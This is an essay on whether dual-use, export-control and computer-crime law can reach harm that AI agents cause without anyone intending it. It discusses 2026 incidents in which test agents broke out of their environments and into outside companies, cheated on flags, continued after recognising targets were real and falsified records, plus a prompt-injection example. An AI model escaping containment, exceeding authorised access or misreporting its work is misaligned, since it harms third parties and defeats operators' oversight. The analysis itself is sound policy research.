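# Dual-use and misuse controls when no human intends the harm

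## What dual-use controls assume about the people behind harm

An item, method or piece of knowledge is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A corrosion-resistant pump can move acid through a fertiliser plant or through a nerve agent factory. An experiment that reveals how a virus gets past a vaccine can lead to a better vaccine or to a weapon. Governments control such things mainly through export controls, the treaties against biological and chemical weapons, the oversight of scientific research and the criminal law on computers. These developed separately and share few institutions or procedures, but most of their rules assume that harm happens when a person obtains a dangerous thing and puts it to a bad use.

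Rules built around human misuse are poorly suited to AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Such a system can start from a harmless instruction and take a step that injures someone, though nobody asked for that step or would have approved it. Whether a rule can cover that kind of harm depends on which assumptions about people it relies on, and whether it would still work without them.

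### Two meanings of dual use

The older meaning of "dual-use" contrasts civil uses with military ones. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* describes a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as applications in terrorism, warfare or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union's test is simpler. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the 2021 EU regulation, defines a dual-use item as any item, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes.

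Biologists and ethicists usually contrast beneficial and harmful uses, rather than civil and military ones. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, keep the two contrasts separate because a civil purpose can be harmful and a military purpose can be good. A drug supplier that released a pathogen to sell the cure would have a harmful civil purpose, while an army that studied how a pathogen spreads through the air, solely to protect people from it, might have a good military one. Their leading example does not involve the military. Australian scientists who wanted an infectious contraceptive for mice added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus, and the resulting strain killed even vaccinated animals. The worry was that somebody might try the same with smallpox. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific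 isolationism and the division of moral labour*, adds that scientists face a dual-use problem only when the risk of bad use is high enough to make it doubtful whether they may go ahead.

Policy attention has shifted from equipment and materials towards research itself. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) illustrates the shift with a 2004 US National Research Council report that treated the characteristics of scientific research as the source of concern. For AI systems, it is more useful to define dual use as beneficial or harmful than as civilian or military, because a civil–military definition would miss purely civilian harm, such as a program emptying a stranger's bank account.

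### How the controls work

Export controls require a company or a researcher to obtain a licence before sending certain things abroad. Some items need a licence because they are on a control list. The EU's list, as EUR-Lex summarises it, covers nuclear materials, electronics, computers, sensors, lasers and much else. An unlisted item still needs a licence if someone intends it for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Applicants must tell the authorities who will use the item, where, and for what.

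The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind states never to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. Because the same microbe or chemical can be a medicine, a pesticide or a weapon, both treaties define what they forbid mainly by purpose, type and quantity. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion.

Research oversight requires a review before an experiment begins. The current American rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), date from 20 July 2026. Before applying for federal money, a project's lead scientist must decide whether the work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways. The scientist attests to the answer in writing, and the institution and the funding agency check it.

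Computer-crime law mostly punishes people after they have entered or damaged someone else's computer without permission. It usually requires proof of a mental element, meaning the intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence that the offence requires. The main access offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentional access, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that the intruder know the access is unauthorised.

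### Three premises

The picture behind these controls breaks down into three premises.

1. The controlled thing does nothing until someone uses it.
2. A human being decides on the harmful use.
3. That person's intention, knowledge or neglect is what the rule detects, deters or punishes.

No statute sets out these premises in this form. They are a reconstruction, though the first two have recognisable precedents. Marris and colleagues, drawing on Brian Rappert's work on weapons bans, report that people commonly treat technology as a neutral tool whose goodness or badness comes from its user. They find this too crude. They argue that whether a piece of knowledge is dangerous depends on its setting, and that a weapons programme also needs organised teams and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by working alongside others and cannot get from a journal article. That criticism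 leaves intact the idea that a human decides on the harm. If anything, it strengthens the first premise, because it means a published paper does even less by itself than policymakers feared.

The regimes depend on the premises to different degrees. Computer-crime law needs all of them, at least for offences that require intention or knowledge, because without a person who meant to get in, the prosecutor has no defendant. Purpose-based export licensing also needs them all, since the duty to apply for a licence depends on what somebody intends to do with the item. List-based licensing depends on them less. The exporter of a listed laser needs a licence whatever anyone plans to do with it, but the laser is listed because of what some person might do with it, and licensing officials look closely at that person. The weapons conventions place the duty on governments, but they still depend on somebody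 having a purpose.

Research oversight has moved furthest from the full set of assumptions. The American policy of 2024 governed "dual use research of concern", defined by reference to results that "could be misapplied to do harm" (wording reproduced in Texas Tech University's *Appendix A*). The researcher could be blameless, but the definition assumed that someone else would misapply the results. The 2026 policy replaced it, and Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), a legal commentary, describes this as a change from a mainly list-based model to a risk-based one. The new prohibition covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed outcome, provided that significant harm to society could follow. Only "seeks" concerns anyone's aims, so the prohibition would cover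 an experiment that unexpectedly made a virus more transmissible as well as one designed to do so.

The U.S. Government policy still penalises people for neglect. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a surprise may lose federal research money for up to five years, even without having chosen a harmful use. The policy also keeps the first premise in its treatment of computer work. It generally permits designing a new biological agent on a computer, with an exception for foreign entities of concern, but requires review of a proposal to create the same agent in a laboratory. The reasoning seems to be that a design can do no harm until somebody builds it.

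Safety rules apply whether or not anyone intends harm. The University of Illinois tells its researchers that biosafety reduces the risk of unintentional exposure or release, while biosecurity guards against theft, misuse and deliberate release. A pathogen doesn't fit the premise that harm requires a user, because it multiplies and spreads on its own, and laboratory containment has always had to account for this. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* covers accidents and inadvertent misuse as well as deliberate misuse. Existing controls therefore already address some unintended harm. It is doubtful whether the rules that require a human decision to do harm, and the mental element that goes with it, can cover such harm. Safety rules may not be able to replace them, because containment designed for a virus does not have to stop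 something that searches for another way out.

### What it means for an AI agent to pursue a goal

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a code interpreter or laboratory equipment. There is no consensus on what defines an agent, according to a framework that Singapore published in January 2026, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed articles. The framework instead describes features that agents commonly share: they plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

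In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treat being agentic as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can achieve harder goals, achieve them in more complex environments, cope better with the unexpected, and work with less supervision. A customer-service program that follows fixed rules scores low because it can't handle requests outside those rules. A program that can research a question, write code to test the answer and revise the code when it fails scores much higher.

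Saying that an AI agent pursues a goal describes a pattern in its behavior: it takes a step, registers the result, uses that result to pick the next step, and tries another route when one is blocked. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, pursued checkmate in this sense, and one could predict its moves by assuming that it did. Shavit and colleagues likewise assume only that one can model the system as having goals, and they expressly separate this from consciousness, moral standing and self-motivation. Words such as "choose" carry the same limited sense. The description also does not make the system a legal person that could own property or stand trial. Some scholars have proposed legal personhood for AI agents, coupled with compulsory insurance, but the definition does not depend on that proposal.

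Every AI agent has a developer, the organisation that trains the AI system, and an operator, the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and its access to tools, accounts or data. Shavit and colleagues divide the operator's role between a deployer, who builds the product around the model, and a user, who tells it what to do. This division matters when the two are different companies. System-initiated harm is harm that no developer, operator or outsider intended and that results from steps an AI agent chose.

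### Four test cases

In a directed attack, a person orders the harm. For example, a criminal tells an AI agent to break into a hospital's network, encrypt the patient records and demand a ransom. The agent may work out every technical step without help, but a human decided on the harmful use and knew what it was. All the old rules can still apply to that person, even if the agent makes the person harder to find.

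An unrequested attack begins with a lawful task. For example, a retailer asks an AI agent to collect competitors' prices. One competitor's site blocks automated visitors, so the agent searches elsewhere, finds a leaked employee password, logs in with it and copies the price database. The retailer never considered a break-in. The second premise fails here because no human decided on the intrusion, yet the victim has suffered what would plainly be a crime if an employee had done it. In 2026, AI agents carried out real intrusions that nobody had ordered.

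An outsider can hijack an AI agent to cause harm. Suppose a firm uses an agent to sort its email, and a stranger sends a message containing text that tells the agent to forward the payroll file to an outside account. The agent treats the text as an instruction and complies. Security engineers call this technique prompt injection. There is a wrongdoer who intends harm, as dual-use controls assume, but the wrongdoer was never the agent's user, and the firm whose agent did the damage is itself a victim. The harm is not system-initiated, because the outsider intended it.

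Careless deployment can cause harm without any attack. A clinic gives an AI agent full administrator rights to clear duplicate files from a server. The agent mistakes the live appointments database for an old copy and deletes it, and patients miss treatment. As in the unrequested attack, nobody decided on the harm, but narrower access would have prevented the error, and negligence is the natural charge.

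Shavit and colleagues sort the dangers of AI agents into abuses, vulnerabilities and failures. The ransom case is an abuse, and the payroll case exploits a vulnerability. The deleted database and the stolen prices both count as failures, because the definition covers agents that miss their objective and agents that reach it in a harmful way. This grouping may be harmless for engineers, but it is a problem for lawyers because it puts a mistake and a theft in the same category. Dividing all AI risk into misuse and accident causes roughly the same problem.

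### Where the disagreement lies

On one view, the controls fail once no human decides on the harmful use. Intention and knowledge must belong to a person, and in the unrequested attack nobody had either: the retailer did not know of the break-in, and the developer did not know of the retailer's project. An export official who asked about the software's end use would have received a truthful and reassuring answer. Deterrence fails too, because the threat of prison works on a person who is weighing up a crime, and nobody was. Negligence could still apply, but in most legal systems it requires that a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of the relevant kind and guarded against it, and AI agents are attractive because their operators need not foresee the steps. Raji and Bashir list unpredictability, the lack of consistent human oversight and uncertainty over whom an agent acts for among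 the concerns that earlier researchers had raised.

The opposing view is that a responsible human can always be found behind an AI agent. Somebody trained the system, somebody connected it to the internet and somebody gave it the task, and rules can govern each of these decisions. The law has long dealt this way with employers, keepers of animals and makers of faulty goods. Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one human entity, which may be a company, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes, because otherwise nobody has a reason to prevent it. They imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have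 kept the authority to spend, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent.

The example supports both sides, because four parties upstream could have prevented the loss, but each of them can blame the other three. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge this, and that in the worst case the blame falls on a party that could not reasonably have done anything. Their remedy, which was only a proposal, is a set of agreed best practices for each role, so that a court or regulator could see who fell short. Their claim that someone ought to be accountable is about good policy, and does not show that any export rule or criminal statute, as written, applies to the person it should.

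The two views are also partly about different things. The pessimistic one concerns rules that require intention or knowledge of a particular harm. The optimistic one concerns responsibility in general, which may only mean paying for the damage afterwards. A retailer could owe its competitor compensation for the copied database without having committed a computer crime. The views do conflict over how much the upstream person must have known. If the retailer's staff had watched the same agent try leaked passwords a month earlier and left it running, it would be easy to find the retailer reckless. But if no one had ever seen a comparable system do this, the retailer's decision to use the agent to collect prices looks much like any other purchase of office software.

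## Computer intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

The retailer's best excuse, that no one had seen a comparable system break in anywhere, became much weaker in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside companies during tests, and Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. The best-documented cases differ from an errand like collecting prices because they come from hacking tests. The developers had told the agents to attack something, though not the companies they broke into.

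### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials and obtained a limited amount of private data. In its forensic summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over four days. It found that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

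METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent a small team to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

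Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they wrongly inferred from a published paper that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while Hugging Face had earlier inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions. METR's explanation has better evidence, since METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning, but it left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

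Nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, but the company chose to run the test with weaker safeguards than its customers get, to find out what the models could do. It also missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of trouble but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted to other intrusions, including one into a non-public Australian government Medicare portal.

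### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had led to break-ins at three organisations. In each run Anthropic had given its model, Claude, a fictional scenario and told it to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a flag. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment. Neither company noticed until the review.

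The most serious harm came from four runs in which the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and it carried on.

A newer model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then mistakenly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unnamed research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and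 compromised one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's staff meant Claude to break into a fictional company only. They overlooked the open connection, did not monitor the runs live, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. Two of the victims had not detected the activity, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description only partly fits Mythos 5, and it is hard to apply to Opus 4.7, which had recognised its mistake and continued.

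Much less is public about the other two developers, Meta and Google. A Reuters explainer in The Indian Express reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, and that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, mentions only that Google had recently made a similar disclosure.

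A smaller incident is closer to the retailer's case. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that an Australian user asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer to make room. Any harm was slight, but the user's request was ordinary.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

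*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to clients, discusses the offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that an intrusion by an AI agent might involve.

| Offence | Mental element | What must also happen |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | The person obtains information |
| Section 1030(a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation, with intent to defraud | The person furthers the fraud and obtains something of value |
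| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission of code, with intent to cause damage | Damage follows |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about damage | Damage follows |

The last of these offences looks the most promising for a prosecutor, since recklessness should be easier to prove against a company that deliberately lowered its safeguards. Cohen and colleagues argue that running a highly capable model with safeguards off and some internet connection could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk. But under this provision the recklessness concerns only the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that somebody intentionally entered a computer without permission. Even section 1030(a)(5)(C), which requires no fault regarding the damage, requires intentional access.

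Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI, and how its experiment differs from the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and did far more damage than he expected. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that the government had to prove he meant to access the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. Unlike Morris, who wrote his worm to enter other people's machines, OpenAI had set its agents to work on software inside its own test environment.

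Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a court allowed a CFAA claim against a car maker whose remote software update caused unintended damage. Here too the company meant to reach the computers. The two cases help a prosecutor who can't prove intended damage, but only if the prosecutor can prove intended access. Anthropic's position is a little weaker than OpenAI's on this point, because Anthropic told Claude to break into a machine over a network. But the intended machine was part of the test, and Anthropic had every right to attack it.

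### Whether an agent's conduct can supply the intent

A prosecutor who finds no human intent might look for it in the agent. The evidence would be unusually good, because these models write out their reasoning as they work. OpenAI published a passage in which an agent wrote that it was attacking a third party and that this was "arguably unauthorized". METR found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, and joined anyway. If an employee had left such notes, a jury would have little difficulty finding that the access was intentional.

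The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes an article by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston. Weil argues that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, "at least for now". Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah thinks courts are not yet likely to find intent in anything but a human. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent did something intentionally, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

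These objections concern two separate steps. A court would first have to accept that a program's conduct can amount to intent, and then find a rule that attributes that intent to the company. For employees the second step is easy, because under *respondeat superior* an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. But the doctrine assumes that the employee is a legal person, which an AI agent is not.

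The legal scholars Gervais and Nay think the first step, attributing intent to an AI agent, is easier than it looks. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they point out that courts already infer intent from conduct and impute it to corporations, which have no minds. On their view, a court could treat an agent's goal-directed behaviour as intent without deciding whether the agent has any inner life. But corporations are an imperfect precedent, because the intent courts impute to them usually originated with a human employee.

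Anthropic's three cases suggest another difficulty. If a model's written reasoning were taken as evidence of intent, Opus 4.7 would have intended unauthorised access, at least after it recognised that the target was real, while Mythos 5 would have had the defence of an honest mistake. Yet Anthropic had made much the same errors in both cases, so its criminal liability would depend on what a model happened to write. That may be tolerable, since an employer's liability can depend on what an employee was thinking. The Hugging Face attack would be harder to judge. One agent noted that its task did not cover Hugging Face, then took another agent's message, "GO", as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record, on a small scale, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

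### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, an appeals court made it harder to treat an agent as the intruder. Perplexity sells a web browser, Comet, with an optional assistant that can carry out tasks on websites for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise such products in its online store. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant's traffic. Amazon sued under the CFAA and obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case continues.

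Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains why the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside on 4 August. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They regarded the assistant, however advanced, as a tool. They found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed the store, because the user's browser communicated with Amazon while Perplexity's servers never did so directly. The judges also applied the rule of lenity, which resolves doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They worried that a broader reading could criminalise people merely for using an AI-assisted browser.

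Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the CFAA applies to AI agents. The Ninth Circuit ruled narrowly, writing that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open cases involving a more autonomous agent or one that contacted a third party's servers directly.

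An agent acting for a user raises a different problem from an agent that breaks in unasked. Perplexity's users sent its assistant to Amazon, and the dispute was over whose access it was. Perplexity also knew that Amazon objected. No user sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face; OpenAI was both developer and operator, and its staff did not know where the agents had gone. If a court also treated these agents as tools, it might conclude that OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face's computers through them. It would then have to decide whether OpenAI had done so intentionally, and the Perplexity ruling offers little help with that.

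If the ruling means that an assistant is a tool and its user does the accessing, the man who wanted a fitness class may be the person who entered the booking system. He would presumably answer that he had asked for a place in the class, not for unauthorized access, and the word "intentionally" should protect him. If it does, the other customer would have no one to accuse of computer crime.

### Recklessness and the prosecutors

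Michael Zweiback, who once headed the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, believes the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. If an agent escaped and did substantial damage, he told the Associated Press, prosecutors would have to consider making an example of the company. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning it was "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and went ahead regardless. His definition is more demanding than that of many American criminal codes, which require only that a person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

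Even the milder definition requires that somebody was aware of the risk. In the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo argues that OpenAI had been warned by the ExploitGym paper, which was published in May and co-written by an OpenAI researcher. In the paper's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted because it got the other 90 by exploiting weaknesses outside the assigned task. This result falls short of a warning that agents would attack another company.

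The company's own observations are stronger evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. But the people who saw the early signs apparently were not the ones who restarted the tests. A prosecutor would need either one person who understood the risk or a court willing to combine what several people knew. The prosecutor would still have to prove the intentional access that section 1030(a)(5)(B) requires, which Zweiback's argument does not establish.

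Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to lower a safeguard, and the risk assessment behind it, because the record can be an effective defence to a charge of recklessness. The record could also count against the company, since a document that describes the risk of escape is good evidence that the company knew about it.

The federal government has so far concentrated on people who mean to commit crimes. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This describes an attack that a person directs. FBI director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau needed to go after people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that it would be wrong to punish people for lawfully creating something that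 a criminal then took and changed. His example involves a criminal third party, and there was none at Hugging Face. Todd Blanche, the Attorney General, has been less specific, promising to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

### What changes once the harm is foreseeable

Foreseeability matters more in civil cases than in criminal ones, because a negligence claim depends on it. OpenAI could argue that nothing like the Hugging Face attack had happened before. Calo points out that later defendants will not have this argument, and that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

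The effect on a criminal charge is smaller. Knowing that one test in a thousand may go wrong does not mean a company intends the failure. But the company would find recklessness harder to deny if it had read the July disclosures and then run the same kind of test with no one watching.

OpenAI's account would help a plaintiff. The company found afterwards that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI could reply that the test was meant to measure the models without those protections. But that reply would not justify the lack of monitoring, which OpenAI already used elsewhere and which would not have spoiled the measurement. The figures are OpenAI's own and were calculated with hindsight, but they suggest that a fairly easy precaution was available.

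It is less clear what an ordinary operator should now foresee. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its publicly released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. A retailer could therefore argue that it had only read about laboratory tests run without those safeguards, and that the product it bought included them. More incidents like the one at the fitness class would weaken that argument.

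The CFAA also allows civil suits, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could base them on recklessness or foreseeability. But the statute lets people sue if they were harmed "by reason of a violation", so it seems a plaintiff would have to prove intentional access, as a prosecutor would. Ordinary negligence claims don't require that proof.

Tokson describes a further disagreement over whether AI companies should be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the damage even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to go that far under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence while the norms for safe testing are still emerging. Anat Lior of Drexel University thinks they could prove it without access to a model's inner workings. She argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light,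 a court may infer fault from the event itself.

Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so a public authority may be the first to test some of these theories.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

In a 2024 essay, *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could leave the people who use these programs immune. They propose that courts apply objective standards instead. A court could ascribe an intention from outward conduct, for instance by presuming that an actor intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ask whether the conduct met a standard of reasonable care. The responsibility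 would fall on the people and companies that design and deploy the program. In their view, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

For the retailer, this means asking whether an employee who logged in with a leaked password would have acted wrongly, and holding the retailer responsible if so. Anthropic used a similar test in its own report, judging that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went that this was no longer just an evaluation. Under an objective standard, the model's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse anyone if a reasonable person would not have shared it.

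The comparison with a human is also the proposal's weak point. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* considers a related approach, asking whether a person who did the same things would have broken the law, and objects that AI agents may think and act very differently from people. It is easy to say what a reasonable employee does with a leaked password, but much harder to say how a reasonable agent would behave among hundreds of others on a message board, because no human employee has been in that position.

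A more serious objection is that the proposal works much better for compensation than for punishment. Negligence has always used objective standards, but serious crimes generally require a guilty mind. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court ruled that a judge may not instruct a jury to presume that a defendant intended the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts. A CFAA prosecution based on presumed intent would conflict with that ruling, and probably with the rule of lenity.

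The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further, proposing that anyone who deploys an AI model should be liable for its actions as if they were the deployer's own. Where liability depends on intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if no one at the company did. The post argues that a fault-based rule encourages companies to build procedures that make them look blameless instead of preventing the harm. Advice to document every guardrail decision gives this worry some support. However, under no-fault liability a careful company would pay as much as a careless one for the same intrusion, and might give up useful tests as a result.

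### California's AB 316 and a possible new offence

Rob T. Lee, of the SANS cybersecurity training institute, asked in a post on X whether "we didn't tell the AI to do that" ends the question of liability. California's Assembly Bill 316 now prevents civil defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. As an operator, the retailer could not use this defence either.

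AB 316 leaves most other defences in place. As The Indian Express explains, a company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the injury, or that others share the responsibility. It can also dispute that the harm was foreseeable. AB 316 removes one defence but creates no new duty, so a plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove the same things as before. It also does not supply the mental element of a crime.

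Legislatures would probably need to create a new offence to punish such intrusions. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a potential gap in Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and asks whether the law should punish anyone whose negligence or recklessness lets loose a system that can do serious damage to real computers. Prosecutors would then have to prove negligence or recklessness in the decision to release the system, rather than a person's intent to break in. Legislators would have to decide whether a system that escapes during a test counts as released, and how capable a system must be for the offence to apply.

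## Knowledge and end use in export control law

Export control law applies earlier than computer-crime law. A company breaks it by sending an item abroad without the required licence, whether or not anyone comes to harm, so the government does not have to prove an intentional break-in, as it does in a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act case. Export law also defines knowledge broadly enough to include future events, so an exporter who expects a customer to put a machine to a forbidden use next year already counts as knowing about that use. If the definition also covers what an AI agent will probably do in the future, it could reach developers and operators who never wanted any harm.

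### What a control list covers

The American list gives each kind of item an entry with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry describes the item by its technical properties, and exporters use it with a chart of countries to determine which destinations require a licence.

ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). An exporter calculates it by doubling the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and multiplying the result by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models, performs about 989.5 trillion steps a second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832.

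Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the limits on chips that BIS set in October 2023. The main part of the control list entry covered any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per unit of area was high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip.

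An exporter can apply this kind of rule by checking the product's specifications and destination. But a weapons programme also needs freezers, valves and office computers, and no government could list all of those without requiring licences for a large part of world trade.

### The steps of a catch-all control

An end-use control, or catch-all, covers items that the control list does not restrict. *EAR Part 744*, a BIS training presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues, explains how the American version works. Suppose a company wants to sell an ordinary laboratory freezer abroad.

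1. The company checks the list. The freezer is not on it, so the company needs no licence so far.
2. It looks at the end use and the end user. Prohibited end uses include nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and in certain countries military and military-intelligence uses. Prohibited end users include those on the Entity List, a public register of people and organisations that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy.
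3. It asks whether it knows of a prohibited end use or end user. If it does, it needs a licence. It also needs one if BIS has informed it of the problem, either in a letter or through a public notice such as the Entity List.
4. It applies for the licence, and officials decide whether the sale may go ahead.

A company that has no such knowledge and has received no notice may ship the freezer, even if the buyer later fills it with stolen pathogens, because the legality of the shipment depends on what the company knew at the time.

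Related rules apply to people rather than goods. No American citizen or company may support a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere in the world, for example by brokering a sale or giving advice, even if no American item is involved.

### What counts as knowledge

Section 772.1 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations defines knowledge. An exporter knows of a circumstance if it is sure that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of a high probability that the circumstance exists or will occur. Officials may infer that awareness from the exporter's conscious disregard of facts it had or its wilful avoidance of facts it could have had. A note to the rule on nuclear end uses states that knowledge includes "reason to know" as well as positive knowledge.

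The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have borrowed from, also equates awareness of a high probability with knowledge. But the Code's provision concerns facts that already exist and excuses a person who honestly believed the opposite, whereas the export definition extends to future events and has no such excuse.

The regulations do not put a number on "high probability". In 2004 BIS proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not", as judged by a reasonable person, but it never adopted the change. An exporter therefore still needs some actual awareness, and the probability presumably has to be well above a mere possibility.

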